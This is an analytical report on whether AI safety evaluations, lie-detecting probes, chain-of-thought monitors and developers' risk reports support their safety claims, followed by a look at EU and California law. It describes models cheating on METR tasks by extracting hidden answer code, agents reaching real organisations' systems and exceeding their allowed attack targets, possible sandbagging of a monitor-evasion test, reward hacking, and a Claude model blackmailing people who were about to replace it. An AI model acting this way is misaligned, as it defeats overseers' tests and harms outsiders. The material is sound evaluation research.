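The trend may continue. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more of its work without writing it out. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), experts said they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI says preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research, but also that the results show the need for auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

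### Useful as support, too weak to carry a release

The best argument for using these methods now, as with exploratory audits, is that people can check what they flag. For example, if a model writes a plan to insert a bug, a person can compare the plan with the code. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda note that the most sophisticated deception they know of in current models still relies on written reasoning, although deception without it would be harder to notice. Probes take little enough compute to run on large numbers of conversations and can help staff decide which ones to read.

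Cooney and colleagues' weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one tool among many, even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lies. Their strong hope is that a detector could support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a harmful goal". They think the weak hope is plausible but the strong one is well out of reach.

The calculation for clean audits also shows how far current lie detectors fall short. Suppose a detector catches 40% of lies and raises a false alarm on 10% of honest answers, which matches the best probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65 on trained lies. If it flags no lie when a model denies having a hidden goal, a 20% prior probability that the model has one falls only to about 14%. To bring that probability below 5% with the same false alarm rate, the detector would have to catch at least 81% of lies of the kind the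 model would actually tell.

No one has shown that a probe can do this. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any of their models to evade the detectors, so a model under pressure to avoid detection could evade them even better. It might even lie clumsily during the detector's validation and more skilfully later.

Probes and chain-of-thought monitors can also miss the same deception. If a developer uses the chain of thought to label examples of deception, validates a probe on them, and then cites both the probe and a chain of thought that shows no deception, both pieces of evidence depend on the chain of thought. The monitor would miss any deception that leaves no trace in the text, and the probe would not have been validated on it. A release decision therefore needs other support, such as safeguards that would limit the damage even if the model were lying.

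| Method | Validated on | Not validated on | Defensible present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for harmful requests | Clearly labelled requests, including some with new jailbreaks, on one small model | Attackers who adapt to the probe | Choosing which conversations to review |
| Linear probe for deception | Lies that researchers told a model to tell | Lies from training (accuracy near chance for the best-known probe), and models that try to evade it | Prompting an investigation when it raises an alarm |
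| Sparse autoencoder | Finding flaws in a dataset and a few planted faults | Finding all of a model's important concepts, or ruling out a fault | Suggesting ideas that auditors confirm in other ways |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | Planted hints, and misbehaviour that the model discusses in its reasoning | Harm that needs little written reasoning or that the text leaves out | Catching openly stated plans, alongside checks that don't use the chain of thought |

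## When should a method be withdrawn or suspended?

A method that is good enough for a use today may not stay good enough, even if nobody changes it. Models may outgrow the test, somebody may find that it was faulty all along, or it may become too dangerous to run, all of which happened in 2026.

### When models outgrow a test

The best-known measure of how much an AI agent can do by itself is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes, and the agent is usually several times faster.

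For most of the tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt them and took an average of the successful times. It has the agent try each task six times, then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *p(t)* is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

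To locate *h*, METR needs both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, and it has been running out of the latter. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already called the larger suite "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for the upper end of its estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

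A safety claim usually needs an upper limit on the model's time horizon, because the developer wants to say that the model can't yet do something. When METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, it cited a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. Mythos Preview's result of "at least 16 hours" has no upper limit, so it can't support the same argument, though it still helps show whether the model is impressive.

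METR published a new version on November 20, more than six months after the notice. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and added in the rest of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. If time horizons double every four months, they roughly tripled between the notice and the new version, while METR's main instrument couldn't measure the leading models reliably.

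The new suite may not last long either. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the length of task GPT-6 Astra can finish at about one human work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the leading models would reach ten work weeks within a year, and paying several experts to spend ten weeks on the same task is expensive.

Forecasts of when a test will become too easy can be badly wrong. Using data up to April 2026, one group of researchers predicted that the time horizon for tasks models do without written reasoning, where a chain-of-thought monitor is no help, could pass seven minutes by 2028. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, close to the top of what the suite can measure, so an annual review would have been too slow.

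A test withdrawn from one use may still be suitable for another. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is one person's analysis on a web forum, and it leaves open whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time. But it supports using the measure to track the speed of progress while being wary of any model's exact horizon.

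### One model, three time horizons

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate then depended on how it scored those attempts.

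| How METR scores detected cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (METR discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A few disputed attempts at long tasks can produce a spread like this. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the evaluators discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With *b* fixed at 0.6, the formula gives time horizons of about 8, 26 and 66 hours.

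In a real fit, *b* changes as well. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. If *b* drops to 0.4, the 50% point moves from 66 hours to 133. Most of that range lies beyond the 16-hour tasks in the example, so the evaluators are extrapolating to untested tasks.

None of the scoring rules is clearly right. An agent that cheats hasn't shown whether it could have done the task honestly. Under its standard rule, METR assumes that it couldn't, which is reasonable for comparing products but makes a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it may be. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview by that rule. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding a badly hidden answer. Discarding attempts that involved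 cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

To settle the question, METR would have to close the loopholes and test the model again, because more runs of the same tasks wouldn't be enough. It might also make the instructions clearer, since it thinks their wording affects how often models cheat.

METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. METR was right to publish all three numbers and to base its conclusion on other evidence. But that evidence was weaker than a working test would have been, because the benchmark scores came from OpenAI and a long-term trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it.

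### When the test is faulty

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are coding tests. They provide evidence about autonomy because a model that can do long programming jobs alone could also do more of the work of building AI. OpenAI tracks this kind of progress under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which dangerous capabilities need stronger safeguards.

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug report or request in a public software project. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests that will check its work. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 to replace an earlier version that had many flawed problems. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

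Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

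OpenAI chose those 138 problems because models often failed them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole set. Still, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were extremely difficult or impossible to solve as described. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Progress on the benchmark had slowed, but that could easily have been because few sound problems remained unsolved.

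Leaked answers raised the scores. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or exact wording for some problems, so they had seen at least part of the test in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Bad tests had also lowered the scores, and nobody can correct the old scores because the size of each effect is unknown. For a safety claim, the lowered scores are more worrying because they make a model look less autonomous than it is.

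OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had checked SWE-bench Pro for leaked answers, but it audited the tasks only after recommending it. In July, about five months after the recommendation, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Scores on SWE-bench Pro had by then risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

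For this audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, which gave a count of 249. Using the lower count, 531 tasks were sound. The best model passed about 587, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. This was possible because some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The model's score of 80.3% therefore can't be read simply as an underestimate of what it can do.

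OpenAI found the faults in both benchmarks with the help of experienced engineers, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But both audits came after the best scores had reached about 80%. The faulty tasks had also distorted lower scores, and a developer has little reason to investigate a test while scores on it are still rising.

### When running the test can do harm

Some cybersecurity evaluations have a model attack computer systems, so a poorly isolated test can harm people who never agreed to take part. In 2026, agents reached the systems of real organisations during both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. OpenAI also reported a July 19 breach of its own systems, and a November forum post in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to that report.

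Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on July 23, a week before it disclosed its first three incidents, and later resumed the evaluations. It wrote about the halt in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Stopping was the right response, but while a hacking test is suspended, the developer learns less about how well its newest models can hack. If it still releases a model on schedule, it has protected outsiders from the test but exposed them to a model that nobody has tested properly. Any decision that depends on a suspended test should therefore wait, or the developer can assume that the model has the dangerous ability and apply the stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did when it couldn't tell whether Opus 5 had crossed its lower biological threshold.

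An unsafe test can still be accurate, so the developer doesn't have to discard its earlier results and can restart the test once the danger is under control. Before restarting, the developer should fix the particular mistake, have someone who didn't build the test confirm that it is isolated from outside systems, and decide whom to warn if something goes wrong. A person with the authority to stop the test should monitor each run.

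A containment failure can also lead to a new test. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time.

That is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside the test. But in June, METR said it found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR added that it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's 0% is the kind of result METR described, and Astra's chain of thought is also harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI therefore needs evidence from outside the test, although none of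 this is evidence that Astra is hiding anything. METR thinks that checking for this kind of evasion requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

METR's warning is unusual because it specifies in advance when a good result should stop being reassuring. Every method that informs safety decisions should come with a similar warning. People who rely on a test need to know the range in which it works, who owns it, when the owner will next review it, and what would make the owner withdraw it.

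The table gives an example for a time horizon test, with invented thresholds, and compares it with METR's page as it stood in early September.

| What users need | Example | What METR's page had |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Self-contained software tasks of up to 16 hours | The 16-hour limit and a description of the kinds of task |
| Owner | A named team that corrects errors and can withdraw results | METR itself, with a dated list of changes and corrections |
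| Review date | At each major model release, and at least every six months | A promise of periodic updates, but no date |
| Conditions for withdrawal | The upper end of the interval is more than ten times the lower end, or a different way of scoring cheating more than doubles the result | None |

The example conditions would have worked fairly well in 2026. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the upper bound of the interval is about 4.7 times the lower bound, which is acceptable. For Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio is about 13, so METR would have had to act by early April, at least a month before it posted its notice. Sol's ratio under the standard rule is only 8, so an owner who checked only the interval's width would have passed it and missed that discarding the cheating attempts multiplies the estimate by six.

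OpenAI's two posts on SWE-bench give detailed reasons for abandoning each benchmark, more than many test users get. But neither post sets a date for checking the next benchmark or states what share of broken tasks would be too many.

Developers could abuse withdrawal by retiring a test just as it starts to give unwelcome results. Setting the conditions for withdrawal in advance makes this harder, especially if an outside evaluator decides whether the test has met them. A developer should also have to say what evidence will replace the old test, and that evidence needs checking too.

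Companies are starting to use records of their own work, which have no fixed ceiling, but the results can look very different from test scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November, estimates that agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. That is far short of the work week reported for Astra on METR's tasks, presumably because real research is messier and requires more background knowledge. In METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, staff using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but someone who saw only the staff's answers could easily overestimate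 how much AI was speeding up the company's progress.

Withdrawing a test should also affect decisions already made. If a developer argued that a model had limited autonomy partly because of its SWE-bench score, the developer should now check whether the argument holds without that score. It can do this only if it recorded which tests each decision relied on.

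## How do research results become safety guarantees, and who is misled?

A sound test can still lead to an unjustified safety claim, because the result usually passes through several documents before the public hears about it. Researchers' findings go into a system card, the developer summarises the card in an announcement, and journalists summarise the announcement. People can overclaim along the way without lying, mostly by treating a failure to find danger as evidence that there is none, describing a narrow test in broad terms, applying a result to a different model or different safeguards, or leaving out the caveats.

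### From "we found nothing" to "there is nothing"

Meta reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" in its tests of Llama 3.1. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, point out that this vague statement was all Meta offered about the model's potential to help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Meta could have written the same sentence after thorough or minimal testing, so it's weak evidence that the model can't help with such weapons.

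In its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also drew a conclusion about the model from a lack of findings, but it explained its reasoning. The alignment assessment had found no hidden goals. This could mean that the model had no unknown dangerous tendencies, that it had some and hid them, or that the assessment never brought them out. Anthropic considered the first explanation significantly more likely and concluded "with moderate confidence" that the model had no such tendencies.

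Anthropic doubted that the model was hiding anything because it seemed bad at keeping secrets. In one test, the model had to complete a side task without a monitor noticing, and it succeeded only about 3.8% of the time when it wrote out long reasoning. But Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had done badly on purpose, which a model with hidden goals would have a reason to do. This argument therefore supports roughly "moderate confidence" at most.

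A developer can also simply report what its search found. After its first scan of old cybersecurity tests missed an incident, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the new search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four again is a useful check on the detection rate, but it is compatible with a rate as low as 51%. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so the check is weaker evidence that the search would detect incidents that look different.

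### A narrow test described in broad terms

Anthropic monitors its models during training for reward hacking. In the first version of the April update, Anthropic wrote that it had tested this monitoring on "a diverse set of realistic reward hacks". Three days later, it corrected the passage to say that it had tested "a key component" of the monitoring. The component caught about 90% of the reward hacks often enough to rate them as severe.

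The correction narrowed the description of the test but did not change Anthropic's conclusion that its monitoring as a whole gives "strong (though not perfect) observability". That may be true, but a system can miss things that one of its components catches. In Anthropic's separate system for monitoring internal use, for example, a second stage discards 95% of the first stage's alarms. When staff planted five transcripts of simulated attacks, the second stage forwarded four of them.

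Broad names for abilities cause the same problem. Stanford HAI criticizes companies for testing narrow tasks and then claiming "reasoning" or "understanding", and says this leads to misguided policy and investment decisions. Another example is calling a benchmark a safety benchmark when it mostly tracks general capability.

### Results from another model or other safeguards

Bowen and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI argue that developers must report results from testing a model both with and without its safeguards. Tests with safeguards show what an attacker can get from the product as sold, while tests without them show what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model.

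They illustrated this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which each answered 70–75% of WMDP's chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with less than 15%. If compliance doesn't depend on whether the model knows the answer, 100 such requests would yield about 36 correct answers from GPT-4o and at most 11 from o1. But someone who fully bypassed the safeguards could get 70 or more from either model.

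Bowen and colleagues call this a proof of concept rather than a formal safety evaluation. They had no access to the models without safeguards, and WMDP's answer key may contain many errors. But the reporting gap was real. Anthropic had published results only for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, not the finished products, while Google had published results only for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards on, so low scores from the two companies would have meant quite different things. OpenAI reported both kinds of results for o1.

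Results also don't transfer reliably between versions of a model. UK AISI gave several Claude models research tasks in which someone had already begun sabotaging the work, and measured how often each model actively continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. Someone who generalized from Opus 4.7 to all Claude models would be wrong about the other three.

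Developers sometimes mix up versions themselves. The day after it published the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of an outside group's findings to match the latest version of that group's report. In a later card, Anthropic had described a change in how it graded one benchmark, but it had produced the published scores before making that change. These are small errors, and Anthropic deserves credit for listing them, but they show how easily a result can be matched with the wrong model, report version or grading method in a document hundreds of pages long.

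### How caveats disappear

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that the model had saturated LAB-Bench, one of its biology tests, and that the company would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". Its report on the Claude 4 models said only that they scored below the threshold, without mentioning this earlier judgment. If a test is too easy to rule out danger in one model, it is also unsuitable for a more capable one. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) lists the omission among many other problems in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

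People who quote a developer can also drop a caveat. Redwood Research opens a blog post with Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", but leaves out the qualifier "with moderate confidence". Redwood has no obvious reason to make Anthropic's claim sound stronger, so the omission is probably a side effect of shortening the text.

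A summary can contradict its own document. Until a correction on June 25, the executive summary of the Mythos 5 card listed the alignment risk as "low", while the main text listed it as "very low". The error overstated the risk, so it wasn't an overclaim. But when Anthropic deliberately raised its rating from very low to low in the September card, someone who had read only the uncorrected summary in June would have seen no change.

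Readers often can't recover the missing context because nobody published it. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of evaluation reports, found that most omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent releases with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests and asked developers to be more open where reporting is still limited.

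### Do companies' results support their conclusions?

Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compared what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded about their models with the results they published. His main complaint is that the companies don't explain how they got from their results to their conclusions.

| Model and danger | The company's conclusion | Published results |
|---|---|---|
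| OpenAI's o3, biology | Its models are "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" | Close to the ceiling on one test, and as good as experts or better on the other three |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, weapons | It "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" | Six multiple-choice tests, with no comparison to people |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, biology | It "remained below the thresholds of concern" | Various scores, mostly without saying what the thresholds mean |
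| OpenAI's Deep Research, hacking | It can't "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level challenges | It solved 70% of them |

OpenAI's unexplained conclusion about o3 may still have been right, since high scores on written tests don't establish how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory. But OpenAI didn't say what result would have changed its mind, so readers couldn't tell whether the tests had influenced the conclusion. Stein-Perlman accepts that DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, but he makes the same complaint about the missing thresholds.

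Stein-Perlman also thinks the companies underestimated their models through poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's score for the newer Sonnet 3.7 was 0.24, so changing the tester affected the score ten times as much as changing the model. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then about 0.72 after it allowed the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, since outsiders can't see enough to check systematically. The examples therefore don't show how large the typical error is.

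Anthropic had noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but, according to Stein-Perlman, didn't explain why. A commenter on his post defended Anthropic's very demanding thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can score very well and still be much less useful in practice. This is plausible, but if it was Anthropic's reason, it should have said so.

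Developers have since published more of their reasoning. Anthropic's April 2026 update has a section on observations that could change its assessment, but Anthropic doesn't name a specific result there that would do so. It says only that many findings could make parts of the assessment inapplicable to a future model.

The policies meant to connect results with decisions have the same weakness. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They think a policy should pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguards. For example, it might say that once a model passes a certain score on a hacking test, its filters must block 99% of attacks. Without a measurable standard for the safeguards, a company can call almost any safeguard sufficient.

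The median score was 18%, with Anthropic the highest at 34% and Cohere the lowest at 8%. Every company scored less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions, and most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

The scores show how far the companies are from Stelling and colleagues' own ideal, which one of the researchers had helped develop in earlier work. They measured which commitments appear in the documents, not how good those commitments are or whether the companies keep them. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the standard isn't wildly unrealistic.

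### What "very low" risk rested on

Anthropic's April update on Mythos Preview is better than the documents Stein-Perlman criticised. In it, Anthropic judges the risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Companies don't usually say that a new product of theirs is riskier than earlier ones. Anthropic also limits the verdict to serious harm made possible by the model's misaligned actions, which excludes misuse by people and honest mistakes by the model. "Anthropic says Mythos is very low risk" would therefore be an overclaim, even though it repeats the company's words.

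The update analyses six ways the model could cause such harm, such as inserting hidden weaknesses into code or poisoning the training data of its successors. For each, Anthropic lists the factors that make harm unlikely and rates how much each one helps. Of the 21 ratings, 11 are "moderate", 10 are "weak" and none is strong.

Several modest safeguards can add up to a very low risk, but only if they don't tend to fail together. If three safeguards each fail 30% of the time, all three fail in 2.7% of cases when the failures are independent, but in 30% when the same weakness defeats all of them. In the update, a likely lack of bad intentions is a factor in the argument about each of the six kinds of harm, so if the alignment assessment is wrong, all six arguments get weaker at once. Anthropic's monitoring provides some independent protection. But Anthropic gives no probability for "very low"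 or "moderate", which makes it hard to check whether its individual judgments justify its overall conclusion.

Anthropic also admits mistakes in the update. In about 8% of training episodes, a technical error exposed the model's written reasoning to the software that assigns rewards. This could have taught the model to write reasoning that looks good, and Anthropic doesn't know whether it did. The company also failed to catch some flawed training tasks before using them. It doesn't believe these errors make the current model significantly dangerous, but says they "reflect a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

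Even this careful document contained an overclaim. The original introduction said that Anthropic would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so". An outside critic objected that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has such a path. Anthropic replied that it had meant only the problems it had found in Mythos Preview, and changed the wording to "an achievable path to significant improvement" on those problems. This is a much weaker claim, because a risk can fall significantly without becoming low.

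Anthropic's August report breaks the argument into smaller claims and grades each one. It rates unnoticed, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but if such misalignment did occur, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other protections would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends mostly on there being no such misalignment, and critics should start with that claim.

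### What reporters kept and left out

Coverage of the April documents included more than the reassuring parts. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best-aligned model and that it probably posed the greatest alignment risk so far. It quoted the admission about standards of rigour, and noted that the worst behaviour seemed to come from earlier versions of the model and that Anthropic now gave less weight to its good experience with previous models. But it left out "very low" and "moderate confidence", so its readers learned about the company's doubts but not its conclusion.

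Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* also reported both halves of the claim about alignment and risk. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, quoted the full verdict, including "higher than for previous models". SiliconANGLE's headline for the August report, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), mentions the concerns but not the overall rating. Four articles are too few to show how the press behaves in general, but these reported the surprising parts more reliably than the degrees of confidence.

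That can exaggerate danger as easily as safety. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* concludes that people have interpreted many tests for scheming in headline-grabbing ways that don't fully reflect the tests' limits. It quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind complaining that most papers on the subject "skip basic scientific rigor". In one famous case, a Claude model in a fictional scenario blackmailed people who were about to replace it. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post had expected a thorough account after all the publicity, but found only a few lines in the system card.

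Both kinds of exaggeration can affect the same test. A developer may treat a good result in an artificial scenario as evidence of safety, while a newspaper treats a bad result in the same scenario as evidence that the model would behave that way with its readers. A scenario too artificial to support one conclusion is probably too artificial to support the other.

### When a seller's figures don't hold up

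Two American enforcement cases show what happens when buyers rely on such claims. Both concerned a figure that customers were supposed to use to judge how far they could trust an AI product, though neither involved a leading general-purpose model.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that the software almost never invented anything serious. At least four Texas hospitals used its products. The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals.

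In the settlement, announced in September 2024, Pieces agreed that if it advertises such figures, it will either explain what they mean and how it calculated them or have an independent auditor check them. The company paid no fine, denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented its error rate accurately. The attorney general didn't publish a measured error rate, so the case doesn't show how often the software was wrong.

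By the rule of three, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the severe error rate is below one in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, this would take people qualified to spot the errors 25,000 hours.

Workado sold a tool to detect AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In its case against the company, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose writing. That is barely better than guessing if half of the texts come from an AI.

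The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been developed to classify academic writing, while Workado marketed the tool for a much wider range of texts. A tool can be very accurate on one kind of text and nearly useless on another, so the marketing also applied a narrow result too broadly. Customers were among those misled, but the errors could easily harm others, such as students. If the tool errs equally often on human and AI texts, a teacher who checks 100 honest essays would expect two false accusations at the advertised accuracy and 47 at the measured one.

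The FTC's 2025 order bars Workado from making accuracy claims about such tools without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to notify customers. Validation for a stated use would require roughly the same. But both cases concerned precise figures, which are much easier to test than a claim of "very low risk". Companies will have a reason to make vague claims if regulators pursue only precise ones.

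### How people read accuracy figures and words like "very low"

Experiments on claims about a model's accuracy suggest how safety claims might mislead readers. In 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach asked people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from an AI model, and told different participants different things about its accuracy. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected their trust in the model, and what they observed could change the effect of the stated figure.

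People can rarely tell from their own experience whether a safety claim is true. Someone who uses a detector every day may notice that it's wrong half the time, but a user of a model with a one-in-100,000 chance of a disastrous failure will almost certainly see it work well, whether or not the developer's safety claim is true. Hospital staff might also miss an invented detail in a patient's summary unless they reread the original record.

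Describing a risk in words doesn't avoid the problem. In a 2009 study, David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which uses terms such as "very unlikely" for defined ranges of probability. Readers' interpretations differed substantially from the panel's definitions, even when they could see those definitions. Anthropic's readers in April had no numerical definitions, so two people could both accept that the risk was "very low" and disagree by a factor of ten or more about how low it was.

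Neither experiment tested safety claims about AI models, so the results don't show how many people such claims mislead, or how badly. The enforcement cases show that particular sellers gave buyers figures that regulators considered unfounded, but they don't measure the resulting harm either. Researchers could measure the effect on readers fairly cheaply. They could give different groups the full risk report, the executive summary or a news article, then ask each group how likely a serious failure is and what they would let the model do.

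## What do regulators and auditors rely on?

A developer's statements about risk matter more when the law attaches consequences to them, such as a fine, an order to withdraw a product or an advantage in court. Several governments now require developers of the most advanced models to assess dangers and disclose their findings. These laws cover whether developers test and report honestly, but contain much less about whether the tests work.

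### Laws on developers

The EU has the most explicit testing duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable models) to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

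The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include supplying misleading information.

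"State of the art" means the best that exists, which may not be good enough. If the best available alignment audit catches four in ten serious faults, a company that uses it has arguably met this part of the standard. Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice adds validity and reproducibility, but companies can show compliance in another way. Neither text sets a minimum detection rate.

Immature tests are a problem for the Commission too. A company ordered to withdraw its model can challenge the order in the EU's courts, where the Commission would have to defend its evidence and show that it acted proportionately. Immature tests can therefore keep a dangerous model on sale, either by wrongly reassuring the Commission or by leaving it without enough evidence to defend an order.

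The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to follow it. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

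SB 53 doesn't set a standard for the tests. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and methods, and explains how it takes account of national and international standards. A company must therefore run the tests it promised to run, but it could comply with the law even if those tests are poor.

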